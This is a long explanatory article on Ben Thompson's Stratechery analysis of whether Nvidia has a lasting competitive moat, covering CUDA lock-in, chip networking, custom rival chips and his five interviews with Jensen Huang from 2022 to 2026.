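# Ben Thompson on Nvidia's Competitive Advantage and His Interviews with Jensen Huang

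## Nvidia, CUDA and Thompson's first assessments in 2022

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies. He started it in 2013 and made it his full-time job in 2014. His essays, called Articles, are free, and subscribers pay for shorter analyses called Updates. In *About*, Thompson lists earlier jobs at Apple, Microsoft and Automattic, and states that he holds no individual stocks in companies he writes about. The newsletter service Substack pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery-in-a-box", according to Acquired's *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022).

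Since 2022 Thompson has repeatedly asked whether Nvidia has a moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profit margins. Nvidia designs graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel and are now the main hardware for AI. Jensen Huang, a native of Taipei who came to a Kentucky boarding school at age nine, founded the company with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem in April 1993. He ran it continuously until he resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, as Thompson recounted in *Obituaries* (2026). Thompson interviewed him five times between March 2022 and March 2026. The first two interviews came before and after a crash in Nvidia's share price.

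### From graphics card to computing platform

Nvidia's cards of the late 1990s were fixed-function, meaning their designers had wired a set list of graphics operations into the chip. Game programmers could use these operations but could not add to them. This made the chips very efficient at drawing graphics, but Huang recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence* that he worried the efficiency would stop mattering. A screen has only so many pixels, while every new generation of chips has more transistors, so eventually any company's chip would draw graphics fast enough and Nvidia would be selling a commodity.

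His solution was the programmable shader, a small program that runs on the GPU and controls how something on the screen looks. *Nvidia's Integration Dreams*, a 2020 Stratechery article, dates the first pixel shader to Nvidia's GeForce 3, from 2001. Because software now did the specialized work, the circuits could be simpler, and Nvidia could fit far more of them on a chip. By 2020, a top card had 10,496 cores.

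The change nearly killed the company. Programmability took up transistors that existing games didn't use, so the chips cost more to make without selling for more. Huang says Nvidia survived because its cards were still the fastest at running those games.

Graphics suits many simple cores because a screen divides into pieces that the chip can compute all at once. Other problems can be divided in the same way. Thompson's examples in 2020 were breaking encryption keys, mining cryptocurrency and, most valuable for Nvidia, training, the stage of machine learning that builds an AI model from data. (Inference is the later stage, when the finished model produces answers.) But a researcher who wanted to train a model on a GPU had to write the calculation as a graphics task, in a language such as OpenGL.

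CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia released in 2006, removed that obstacle by letting programmers write GPU programs in general-purpose languages without knowing any graphics. Nvidia had laid some of the groundwork earlier. Microsoft's graphics standard required only 24-bit numbers, but Nvidia's GeForce FX cards adopted the 32-bit format of ordinary processors so that a scientific program would give the same answer on either kind of chip. Nvidia's engineers had also learned from Cg, an earlier attempt at a programming language, that the cores needed a shared pool of memory.

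Huang then decided that every Nvidia chip, including the gaming cards, would run CUDA, and that every generation would run code written for the one before. This cost Nvidia money for years. He reasoned that developers want a large installed base, and that a base only grows large if its chips are compatible with each other.

To attract developers, Nvidia had to write compilers and libraries (collections of ready-made routines), seek out possible users and sometimes do almost all the work of moving their applications to CUDA. Scientists were among the first to adopt CUDA. In an early letter to shareholders, Nvidia reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to build the world's fastest supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Nvidia reported more than 300 libraries and nearly 5 million developers.

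### How the lock-in works

CUDA is free but runs only on Nvidia's chips, which is where the company makes its profit. Thompson wrote in 2020 that CUDA is limited to those chips in large part because Nvidia hand-tuned so many of the routines for them.

Suppose a team at an online shop trains a model to recommend products. Its code calls routines from cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, instead of spelling out every multiplication. To switch to a competitor's cheaper chip, the team has to replace each Nvidia routine with a counterpart, or write its own where none exists. It has to retest the code, because another chip may round numbers differently or add them in another order, and these small differences can build up over a long training run. It also has to retune the code, since code that keeps an Nvidia chip busy may leave a different chip waiting for data. All of this delays the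 team's other work. If the team stays with Nvidia, its old code runs on the next generation of chips, usually faster.

A company pays most of that cost once, but it saves money on every chip it buys. Suppose the move takes $10 million of engineers' time and the competing chip is $5,000 cheaper. A company that needs 200 chips saves $1 million on hardware and ends up $9 million worse off. A company that needs 100,000 chips saves $500 million, fifty times what it spent on the move. Software like CUDA is therefore much better at keeping small customers than large ones, which matters a good deal for Nvidia because its largest customers are among the richest businesses in the world.

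### "Intel to Aggregators' Windows"

Thompson published his first interview with Huang on March 28, 2022, after the spring GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. He described Nvidia's history as a direct progression from graphics to a "massive software moat" and asked whether Huang had really planned it. Huang replied that all of it "was done on purpose", and added that Thompson had left out the mistakes. Thompson preferred to compare Nvidia to Apple, which also sells expensive hardware differentiated by its own software.

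Thompson pressed Huang on whether AI needs one company to build every layer, from chip to application tools, or whether Nvidia favored that arrangement because it already owned the layers. Huang answered that deep learning had needed a new processor, a new compiler and new software frameworks all at once, and that Nvidia's GPU happened to be the best processor available when this began. His answer explains how Nvidia got ahead, but it does not show that customers would always have to buy the layers together.

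Thompson drew on his best-known theory, which concerns companies he calls Aggregators. Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* (2017) defines an Aggregator as a company that deals directly with its users, can serve each additional user at no extra cost, and has so many users that suppliers come to it on its terms. His main examples are Google and Facebook. Where content is endless, the money goes to whoever helps people find what they want. Huang had described this task as a job for AI, which would pick the few things to show on a phone from a trillion on the internet. Thompson wrote that Nvidia could be "the Intel to Aggregators' Windows". In the PC era, users saw Microsoft's Windows, Intel supplied the processor underneath, and both companies grew rich.

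One weakness in the analogy is that Google and Facebook own the software that ranks their results and can rewrite it whenever the savings justify the effort. Thousands of independent companies wrote the programs that tied Windows to Intel's chips, so Microsoft could not have moved them all to other chips by itself. Google was already designing its own AI chips, a fact Thompson added to his analysis six months later.

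Near the end of the interview, Thompson asked what Huang would tell people who thought Nvidia was only making money on cryptocurrency. Huang spoke at length about what intelligence is and what AI would soon predict, but did not mention cryptocurrency.

### The slump and the September interview

By mid-September 2022 Nvidia's shares had fallen 55% since the start of the year, the largest drop of any technology stock worth $100 billion or more, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Is on Sale and Cathie Wood Is a Big Buyer*. On August 8 the company had warned investors that its quarterly revenue would be $6.70 billion, over $1 billion less than it had forecast. NVIDIA (2022) reported gaming revenue of $2.04 billion, down 44% from the previous quarter. Data-center revenue, which includes the AI chips, was $3.81 billion, up 61% from a year earlier but only 1% from the previous quarter. The final results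 that NVIDIA (2022) published on August 24 show that earnings per share fell 72% from a year earlier. Thompson called the warning "bad on the surface and even worse in the details" in an Update that Stratechery summarizes in its archive.

He spoke to Huang again that September, for Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*. Huang said of the glut of unsold graphics cards, "I don't think we could have seen it." Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, which Thompson had thought would protect it from the industry's booms and busts. Huang explained that Nvidia owns the wafers as soon as it orders them. Pandemic shortages had stretched delivery times from four months to a year and a half, so in 2022 Nvidia was receiving what it had ordered in the rush of 2021. It responded by delaying its new Ada generation of cards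 and cutting prices on the old one. Huang called the outcome "two fairly horrific quarters" and expected the company to recover quickly.

Thompson found this "a bit generous". Two analysts, Tae Kim and Doug O'Laughlin, had predicted the fall in the stock earlier that year. He conceded that their warnings probably came too late to help, since Nvidia had placed the orders in the middle of the pandemic.

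Nvidia also announced a cloud service, Omniverse Cloud. In March, Huang had said that Nvidia would not spend its resources on anything that already existed, and would offer services only where nobody else wanted to. He now argued that Omniverse Cloud was such a case. The service was built around Nucleus, a shared database of 3D objects that was exact enough for manufacturers to design with and open to users in any company's cloud. Huang expected to earn money from the GPUs that ran the service, the database, and simulation tools for industry. Nvidia would give makers of games and social networks free software for displaying virtual worlds, but would not build games or social networks itself. The plan kept Nvidia from competing directly with Amazon or Microsoft in renting out general computing power, which was prudent because they were also its customers.

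### The argument of "Nvidia In the Valley"

*Nvidia In the Valley*, which Thompson published on Stratechery on September 26, traces the earlier boom to three sources: people stuck at home buying gaming cards, large internet companies buying GPUs to train AI models, and a rush to mine Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners earned Ether by having their computers solve puzzles, a system called proof-of-work, and GPUs were good at the puzzles. That September, Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake, in which participants put up coins as a deposit instead of solving puzzles. Miners' GPUs immediately became useless for mining Ether, and they couldn't be switched to Bitcoin, which is mined with custom chips. The old cards flooded the second-hand market just as Nvidia's late pandemic orders reached the shops.

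His account focuses on Nvidia's own business. Bloomberg News' *Chip Giant Nvidia's Stock Slump Fails to Remove Its Pricey Tag* (2022) also attributes the fall to rising interest rates, which had hurt highly valued shares in general. Even after the fall, investors still valued Nvidia highly, at more than 30 times projected earnings.

Thompson treated the glut and the end of mining as temporary. He compared Nvidia's situation to John Bunyan's *Pilgrim's Progress*, whose hero defeats a monster in one valley and then has to cross a longer, darker one. He expected Nvidia to overcome the monster, its excess inventory, but had doubts about the longer valley because Huang was spending heavily on three futures that had not yet arrived.

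Nvidia had given part of each gaming chip to ray tracing, which computes the path of light through a scene instead of using shadows prepared in advance, and to AI that generates whole frames, but few games needed either. The chip in Nvidia's top card measured 608 square millimeters. AMD, its main competitor in graphics, was about to launch a design with a main chip half that size and six small memory chips, mostly made with cheaper manufacturing processes. Thompson cited the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought AMD could now deliver ordinary gaming performance at lower cost for the first time in nearly a decade.

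The essay's discussion of data centers has mattered most since. Huang believed that fast chips were no longer enough and that Nvidia should supply whole systems, with its own processors, networking and software. But the biggest buyers were hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they already had their own systems. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had invented its own networking. It needed chips for training but disliked paying Nvidia's margins and was designing its own chip. Thompson expected all the largest companies to do the same. Nvidia would then depend on ordinary businesses, which would want complete systems because they could not build their own. It needed these customers before the largest ones stopped buying.

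Omniverse looked further off still. Somebody had to create the objects for it, and whole industries had yet to see why they needed it.

Thompson still sided with Huang, with conditions. He argued that Nvidia could charge high prices because it had taken similar risks before, with shaders and then with CUDA, and that if the new bets paid off, it would have earned its future margins too. He didn't estimate how likely that was or when it might happen. The precedent is less reassuring than he made it sound. Nvidia survived the shader years because its chips were the best at the work customers already had. That was still true for training AI models in 2022, but by Patel's figures, Nvidia's lead in gaming had become small.

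OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the September interview, as Thompson reminded Huang in their next Stratechery interview, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI’s iPhone Moment*. Both men had already been aware of the technology behind it. Huang had said in September that large language models made it possible to go into almost any company and offer to automate a hard problem. Yet when Thompson asked how he measured progress, Huang pointed to the spread of Nvidia's software tools, one of which 35,000 companies were using, and made no forecast of demand for data-center chips. The US government had just imposed its first export controls on AI chips, and no one knew how much business Nvidia would lose in China. *Nvidia In the Valley* had described a race between the hyperscalers' own chips and the arrival of smaller customers. Thompson had not considered that the hyperscalers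 might design their own chips while also buying more and more of Nvidia's for years.

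## The demand boom and "Nvidia On the Mountaintop", 2023 to 2024

Thompson interviewed Huang for the third time in March 2023, almost four months after the release of ChatGPT. Huang had told investors in February that his views of the year had "dramatically changed", and Thompson asked why, since earlier GPT models had been public for some time. Huang said that ChatGPT was more capable and easier to use than he had expected, and that the reaction surprised him just as much. Within about sixty days, he said, every cloud and software company was asking what it meant for them, and investors were funding hundreds of startups. Executives who had enjoyed his keynotes without acting on them now called to say they understood.

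Demand rose for both training and inference. Cloud companies that were already training large language models wanted bigger ones sooner. Microsoft and Google were adding AI to their office software, which meant running models for very many users. Nvidia had turned its existing technology into four inference products in about six months.

Thompson couldn't reconcile this with Nvidia's accounts, because in late 2022 the company had written off unsold chips and orders for chips that TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, had apparently not yet made. Huang answered that Nvidia had expected a much bigger 2022, in data centers as well as gaming, and that customers now wanted its new Hopper chips more than the older Ampere ones. So Nvidia had developed the right product but had not foreseen when the boom would come.

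Nvidia also could not simply order more chips. Huang described the GPU that Nvidia sold to data centers as eight linked chips in a 70-pound machine with 35,000 components. Buyers also needed switches, cables, floor space and power equipment. Analysts worried about year-long waits, but Huang told reporters that Nvidia had "ample supply for the year", according to Fierce Electronics (2023). By August, Thompson was writing that startups rented Nvidia's chips "if they can get it".

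Huang also said that about 80% of the world should use the cloud companies' AI services rather than work with Nvidia directly. Thompson saw a danger in this because those customers would never use CUDA directly, and Meta was developing PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, in ways that could let the same code run on other companies' chips. Huang replied that he didn't mind whether partners used CUDA and that Nvidia should work on problems only it could solve. He didn't say what would happen to Nvidia's prices if customers stopped caring whose chips they used.

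### The comparison with Cisco

On August 23, 2023, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $13.51 billion, double that of a year earlier. Data-center revenue rose 171% to $10.32 billion, according to TelecomTV's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2024* (2023). The company forecast about $16 billion for the next quarter, roughly $3.5 billion more than analysts expected. These figures were startling at the time, but Nvidia reported seven times as much revenue, $96.2 billion, for the same quarter of 2026.

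Thompson responded on August 28 with Stratechery's *Nvidia On the Mountaintop*, a sequel to the essay he had written during the slump eleven months earlier. Investors were asking whether Nvidia was the new Cisco, whose routers carried internet traffic during the dot-com boom and whose shares collapsed when the boom ended. Thompson thought it was not in the near term, but that the comparison fit better in the long term.

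Thompson pointed out that Nvidia had already had its crash, whereas Cisco never had a second boom like this one. Nvidia's revenue was climbing about as steeply as its share price, and its profit was rising too. Dot-com startups had bought their own routers and servers, whereas AI startups rented chips from the large cloud companies. Those companies provided over half of Nvidia's revenue and could earn money from the hardware immediately.

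But renting did not remove the risk of failed startups. A startup's cloud bill normally grows as it gains customers, but one that trains a model has to spend money before it has any. If the model doesn't attract customers, the spending stops. Nvidia was most dominant in training, so its most secure business was also the one most likely to shrink if the startups failed. Inference rises and falls with use, so Thompson considered it a steadier source of income for cloud companies, but he expected Nvidia to face its first serious competition there.

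Thompson credited Nvidia with a software moat in CUDA's developers and libraries, and a hardware moat in its ability to make a huge fleet of chips work as a single GPU. Nvidia had also paid TSMC in advance for manufacturing capacity, and was lucky to want more when TSMC's other customers for high-performance chips were in a slump. Amazon was designing its own chips and Meta was backing PyTorch, but Thompson thought Nvidia had a big lead. He thought the ChatGPT frenzy was adding to that lead, because more Nvidia chips in use would attract more developers.

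The biggest risk Thompson named was how much people would eventually use AI, which Nvidia couldn't control. The market that Cisco's investors had imagined did arrive, with broadband and then smartphones, but by then Cisco had many competitors. Thompson expected companies to spend several years building the obvious business applications of AI. He suggested that virtual worlds generated by AI on request could be as big as the smartphone. They would become affordable only if a glut of GPUs pushed the price of computing down towards the cost of electricity, which would benefit users but not Nvidia's shareholders.

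In a later Update, quoted in Birchtree's *NVIDIA is doing the iPhone thing*, Thompson said that sales figures could not settle the matter while chips were scarce, because they measured how many chips Nvidia could make. He compared Nvidia to Apple in the years before Apple could supply enough iPhones.

On the August earnings call, Huang responded to the fear of a glut by arguing that CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software, had become too slow, expensive and power-hungry for large-scale computing. He said data centers should spend their money on "accelerated computing", meaning GPUs and the software written for them. Thompson interpreted this to mean that any GPUs not needed for AI would take over work that CPUs were doing.

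Thompson agreed that power and space were real limits, but he doubted that CPU work would move to GPUs. Software for CPUs is easier to write, and most of it already exists. Cloud companies might like to use their data centers more efficiently, but their customers decide what runs there. Runtime's *General-purpose computing isn't going anywhere* similarly objected that an ordinary business application would have to run far better on an expensive GPU to justify the switch. The expense of rewriting software, which had helped keep CUDA code on Nvidia's chips, also discouraged companies from moving CPU software to them. Thompson concluded that GPUs would need applications that only GPUs could run. He was confident these would come, but said that nobody, including Huang, knew when.

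### Linked chips as a second moat

A large AI model does not fit on one chip. A model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, had 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five chips just to hold the model. Training needs several times more memory, and finishing it in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips. These chips have to keep exchanging results, and they are idle while they wait for each other.

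Suppose 1,000 chips each calculate for one second and then exchange results before the next step. If the exchange takes a tenth of a second, the chips are busy 91% of the time. If it takes a full second, they are busy half the time, and the buyer gets the work of 500 chips after paying for 1,000. Faster chips help less when the exchange is slow. Doubling their speed cuts the step with the one-second exchange from 2 seconds to 1.5, a speedup of a third, but cuts the step with the tenth-of-a-second exchange from 1.1 seconds to 0.6, a speedup of more than 80%. Huang made the same point in the March interview, saying that faster processors need faster connections and that with slow connections the benefit of adding more chips levels off sooner.

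A competitor that matches Nvidia's chip has therefore matched only part of what Nvidia sells. The networking moat also protects Nvidia where CUDA is weakest, with the largest customers. A customer with 100,000 chips can pay to rewrite its software once, but slow connections would slow every training run, and the lost time tends to grow with the number of chips. The largest customers can respond by designing their own networks, as Meta and Amazon had begun to do.

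Nvidia's NVLink connected the chips inside a server. To connect servers to each other, Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. It announced the $6.9 billion deal in March 2019, after Intel had reportedly bid $6 billion (Dobush, 2019, *Nvidia Outbids Intel to Acquire Israeli Chipmaker Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*). The Next Platform's *Connecting The Dots On Why Nvidia Is Buying Mellanox* estimated that the price was about 5.5 times Mellanox's expected revenue for that year, and added that building a networking business or buying another would also cost billions. "The computer no longer starts and ends at the server," Huang said in the announcement (quoted in Data Center Frontier, *NVIDIA to Acquire Mellanox in $6.9 Billion HPC Deal*). The purchase closed on April 27, 2020, after China approved it.

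Nvidia's networking revenue almost doubled in the year to the August 2023 results, its finance chief Colette Kress said in MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Data-center revenue grew even faster, which suggests that networking mattered most as a reason to buy the GPUs. *Nvidia On the Mountaintop* does not mention Mellanox, the networking company Nvidia bought, but in *Obituaries* Thompson credits the purchase with putting Nvidia on the path to the large-scale training that made language models possible.

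### "Nvidia Waves and Moats"

In March 2024 Huang presented Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in a hockey arena in San Jose. Thompson recalled in Stratechery's *Nvidia Waves and Moats* that earlier keynotes had covered robots, weather, biology and dozens of CUDA libraries, because Nvidia was still looking for uses for its chips. Generative AI was now such a use, and Huang spent much of this keynote on a single product launch.

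Blackwell relied heavily on Nvidia's skill at linking chips. Each GPU was two pieces of silicon that worked as one, and a new liquid-cooled rack connected 72 GPUs. Nvidia claimed that the rack ran language models up to 30 times faster than the same number of H100s. In Nvidia's training comparison, the old and new systems both finished the same job in 90 days, but the Blackwell system used far fewer GPUs and less power. Thompson inferred that a Blackwell fleet as large as existing GPU fleets could train a much larger model.

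In August Thompson had written that the boom was strengthening the position of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. He now argued that it was also making CUDA easier to avoid, because so much new work was built on finished models. A company that builds a customer-service tool by sending questions to a model writes no GPU code and has little reason to care which chip runs the model. Nvidia's high prices also gave everyone a motive to look for alternatives. Thompson thought the pressure to escape CUDA and the chance of doing so had never been greater, although escape was still distant for lower-level work such as training.

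Nvidia responded with Nvidia Inference Microservices, or NIMs. Each NIM packages an AI model with the software needed to run it, already tuned for speed. Huang imagined companies assembling teams of NIMs, with one splitting up a task and passing the parts to others that specialized in, say, accounting software or statistics. Nvidia planned to make NIMs freely available but have them run only on its GPUs, extending its CUDA strategy to companies that use models instead of building them.

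The lock-in looks weaker this time. NIMs use industry-standard interfaces, so a customer could replace one with a competing service without rewriting everything around it. Thompson himself called NIMs an attempt at lock-in, and wrote of "re-digging" a moat that the AI boom was threatening. He saw another attempt in DGX Cloud, a service launched in 2023 that rented out Nvidia systems housed in other companies' data centers. He compared its likely customers to businesses that kept buying Intel's server chips because they had standardized on them, even after AMD's became better.

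Thompson also noticed that Nvidia seemed to be restraining its prices. A report, since removed from the internet, had put the manufacturing cost of one Blackwell chip at twice that of the H100, with a much smaller price increase than expected. It speculated that Nvidia was worried about AMD and about customers' own chips. Nvidia did forecast somewhat lower margins, but the pressure did not last. In August 2026 it was still forecasting a gross margin of 74%. In an Update from later in spring 2024, which Stratechery's *Nvidia* summarizes, Thompson explained such strength by arguing that the company depended on being the best and not necessarily on being integrated. If so, customers could leave whenever another product became better.

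### DeepSeek and the two moats

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion in market value, the most any company had lost in one day (Investing.com, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released models that competed with leading American ones and had apparently cost very little to train. Most coverage linked the fall to DeepSeek, though Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* disputed that it was the cause.

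Thompson examined the cost in *DeepSeek FAQ*, which he published on Stratechery the same day. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Thompson found the number plausible but stressed that it covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia had given slower connections to comply with US export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. To work around the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic that this design normally creates between chips and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

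DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering could replace some of what Nvidia's systems provided, so Nvidia's networking moat looked less secure. Thompson argued that American labs had spent little time on such engineering because Nvidia kept shipping better systems and it was easier to pay for them.

The implications for CUDA were more mixed. CUDA could not control the chip's processing units in the way DeepSeek wanted, so its engineers wrote part of their code in PTX, a lower-level language. This bypassed CUDA but still tied the code to Nvidia's GPUs, because PTX is made for them. Thompson saw a better opening for competitors in inference. If a model could run on a single AMD chip, AMD's slower connections between chips would no longer matter. Reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer, also made it more worthwhile to build chips only for inference.

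He gave three reasons why Nvidia might still benefit. DeepSeek's methods might achieve even more on better chips, cheaper inference should lead people to use more of it, and reasoning models needed more computing power to produce better answers. The second reason depends on demand growing faster than costs fall, and in 2023 he had said nobody could be sure of future demand. He concluded that "Nvidia isn't going anywhere", but that its shares faced uncertainty investors had not yet priced in.

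Three weeks later Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which seemed to Thompson to be state of the art. According to Stratechery's summary of his February 18 Update, he saw the model as evidence of Nvidia's power and concluded that AI companies were under more pressure to spend.

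## Custom chips, limited power and the weakening of CUDA, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 Nvidia's biggest customers were also becoming its rivals. Google had designed an AI chip called the TPU. Amazon had designed one called Trainium, and was renting out the latest version for significantly less than Nvidia's H100. Huang responded at the GTC conference in March 2025, arguing that a data center's electricity is limited, so its owner should care less about the price of a chip than about how many tokens it produces per megawatt. Thompson wrote up the argument in an Update at the time, and quoted it again in *AI on the Ballot* (2026), after that November's midterm elections.

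### When power is the limit

Huang's example was a 100-megawatt site. With 45,000 H100s it would produce 300 million tokens, and with 85,000 of the newer GB200 GPUs it would produce 12 billion in the same time, according to LTIMindtree's *Inside the NVIDIA GTC 2025 Keynote*. At the same price per token, the GB200 site would earn forty times as much revenue from the same amount of power.

Some of that gain came from software. *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* puts the gain at up to 25 times with the new chips at equal power, and 40 times with Dynamo, a program that distributes inference work across a data center's GPUs. Huang also assumed that reasoning models would need tokens generated ten times faster. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, called such factors "completely made up".

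A bigger problem is that Nvidia made both chips in the comparison. Thompson thought Huang had chosen the H100 because Amazon was measuring its discount against that chip. A cloud company with its own chip would have to match Nvidia's newest product, and then the next one a year later.

A more useful comparison sets Nvidia's latest chip against a custom chip that is cheaper and somewhat less efficient. In May 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*, Huang put a one-gigawatt site at $30 billion for land, building, power and operation, and $50 billion for the computing equipment, which is $3 billion and $5 billion per 100 megawatts. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose a 100-megawatt Nvidia site sells $16 billion of tokens over its life, and the custom equipment costs half as much as Nvidia's but produces 75% as many tokens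 per megawatt.

| | Site | Equipment | Token sales | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 100 MW | $3.0bn | $5.0bn | $16.0bn | $8.0bn |
| Custom chip, 100 MW | $3.0bn | $2.5bn | $12.0bn | $6.5bn |
| Custom chip, 133 MW | $4.0bn | $3.3bn | $16.0bn | $8.7bn |

At 100 megawatts, the custom chip saves $2.5 billion but gives up $4 billion in sales, so it is less profitable than Nvidia's even at half the price. If the operator can get a third more power, the custom chip recovers those sales and becomes more profitable. Nvidia's advantage also depends on the price of tokens. If that price halved, the Nvidia site would only break even, while the custom chip on 100 megawatts would still make $0.5 billion.

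Thompson asked Huang whether efficiency mattered less in places with plenty of power. Huang replied that every data center has a fixed size, whatever the country. He said that for a poor enough chip, "even free is not cheap enough", because a chip with half the performance per watt needs two sites, which cost $60 billion before the owner buys any equipment.

By Huang's own figures, an Nvidia gigawatt costs $80 billion in total. A chip half as efficient needs two one-gigawatt sites to match its output, and those sites cost $60 billion before they are equipped. To match Nvidia's total cost, the buyer would have $20 billion left to equip both, 80% less per gigawatt than with Nvidia. A free chip would cost more per token only if it produced less than 37.5% as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's. In March 2026 Huang gave Thompson lower estimates of $50 to $60 billion for a gigawatt, including $15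 to $17 billion for land, power and building. At the middle of those ranges, the threshold for a free chip falls to about 29%. Huang's argument is strong against a very inefficient chip, but a rival that comes close to Nvidia's efficiency can compete on price wherever more power is for sale.

### Google and Amazon as suppliers

Outsiders can't easily establish whether TPUs and Trainium come that close. In an April 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that Nvidia offered the best performance for the total cost of owning and running the equipment. He invited both teams to publish results on InferenceMAX, a public benchmark, and predicted that they wouldn't, according to notes in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang — "Will Nvidia's moat persist?"* (2026).

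Chip purchases by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, are better evidence, and Thompson discussed them in *Nvidia's Risky Business* in August 2026. Anthropic may have started using TPUs and Trainium because Google and Amazon were the companies able to fund it. But it was later buying TPUs outright for its own data centers, which suggested to Thompson that they were cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. He quoted an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would directly buy more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. It was renting hundreds of thousands more from Google, and Meta had agreed to rent some too.

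Anthropic's choice shows that a leading lab can do without Nvidia. But Anthropic is an unusual customer, since Google and Amazon are its investors as well as its suppliers, so its choice is weaker evidence of what an ordinary company would pay or how much work it would have to do to do the same.

Nvidia had also begun selling to companies that design their own chips. Under a program called NVLink Fusion, a customer can buy Nvidia's technology for linking chips and use it with its own chip. Thompson told Huang in May 2025 that this was a "total contrast" to the message he had heard at GTC two months earlier. Huang said he still believed Nvidia's complete system was better, but wanted to serve customers however they liked.

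### From one GPU to three kinds of rack

A language model runs in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the question and any documents that come with it, which takes a lot of calculation. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and move a lot of data in and out of memory for each token. An operator can set up a system to serve many users slowly or a few users very fast, and the possible combinations of speed and number of users form a curve.

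At GTC 2025 Huang presented this curve as a reason to buy GPUs. Foundation Capital's *NVIDIA’s "AI Factory" Bet* quotes Thompson as saying that a custom chip was limited to one point on the curve, while GPUs could cover all of it. That May, Huang told Thompson that a system good at only one kind of work would sit underused, and that splitting a data center among too many designs would make it hard to move work around.

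Ten months later, at GTC 2026, Nvidia announced separate racks for three kinds of chip. One held its new Vera Rubin GPUs, another held only CPUs, and the third held chips based on the designs of the startup Groq. Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its employees. Groq's chips generate responses very quickly but produce fewer tokens in total.

The new system divides the work more finely. The GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which refers back to the conversation so far and needs a large memory. The Groq chips do the feed-forward calculations, which make up most of the rest of decode, according to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang and Andy Grove, Groq LPUs, Hotel California* (2026). Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia’s Groq tie-in* reports that Nvidia claimed up to 35 times as many tokens per watt at the highest speeds. That figure compares a combination of Groq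 chips and Vera Rubin GPUs to the previous GPUs alone, so some of the gain comes from the newer GPUs.

Thompson raised the change with Huang just after the keynote, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He said GPUs had covered the whole curve a year earlier but now didn't quite seem to. Huang answered that they still covered it better than any other system, and that Groq extended the fast end. He said Nvidia had been working on dividing up inference for two or three years, and he thought everyone should have seen where it was heading when it released Dynamo. He added that coding agents had since made speed worth paying for, because software engineers cost so much that he would gladly pay for an agent that worked ten times faster.

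He did not recommend Groq racks to everybody. For a company with mostly free users, they would add expense and use up power that could serve those users. The racks made sense for businesses like Anthropic and OpenAI, which could sell more tokens than they could produce.

Huang gave a similar answer about CPUs, which he had described in 2023 as too slow and power-hungry for large-scale computing. "We were never against CPUs," he said. Agents use databases and other ordinary software, and expensive GPUs sit idle while that software runs. If a task takes eight seconds on the GPU and two on the CPU, a GPU ten times faster cuts the total from ten seconds to 2.8, two of which are spent on the CPU. Nvidia designed its Vera CPU to finish each CPU job quickly, whereas cloud companies usually want as many cores to rent out as possible.

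Huang is persuasive about the engineering, because Dynamo had already separated prefill from decode. But his sales argument changed between 2025, when he warned customers against specialized systems that might sit idle, and 2026, when he was selling one. In Thompson and Andrew Sharp's *Please Listen to My Podcast*, Sharp, who co-hosts a podcast with Thompson, called the new message a "near-perfect inversion" of the old one.

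According to Stratechery's summary of his Update, Thompson called the event an important inflection point and thought Nvidia wanted to meet every need so that no customer would have a reason to leave. He also thought the company was particularly worried about a market dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic. Those are the customers Huang had in mind for Groq and the ones best able to use other chips.

Thompson soon qualified the case for speed. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* predicts an "increasingly heterogeneous" mix of AI chips, but argues that speed will stop mattering for agents working with no human waiting. The two views are compatible because Huang's engineer is waiting for an answer. The market for Groq racks depends on how much of agents' work someone is waiting for.

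### Scarce chips, borrowed money and building permits

Throughout this period Nvidia sold everything it could make, so its sales still reflected supply rather than demand, as Thompson had said when comparing it to the early iPhone. SiliconANGLE also described supply as the limit on Nvidia's business after the company's August 2026 results.

According to Nvidia, Huang said at GTC 2026 that he expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027. When Thompson asked him what was holding the industry back, he said everything was close to its limit and "you couldn't double anything, really." Thompson suggested that Nvidia gained more from scarcity than anyone else, since its chips made the best use of limited power and it had already reserved manufacturing capacity. Huang said only that Nvidia had planned well and that he wished sites and power would become available faster.

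That March Thompson wrote that he no longer thought AI was a bubble, because agents needed so much computing. By August he was worried about how customers would pay for the computing.

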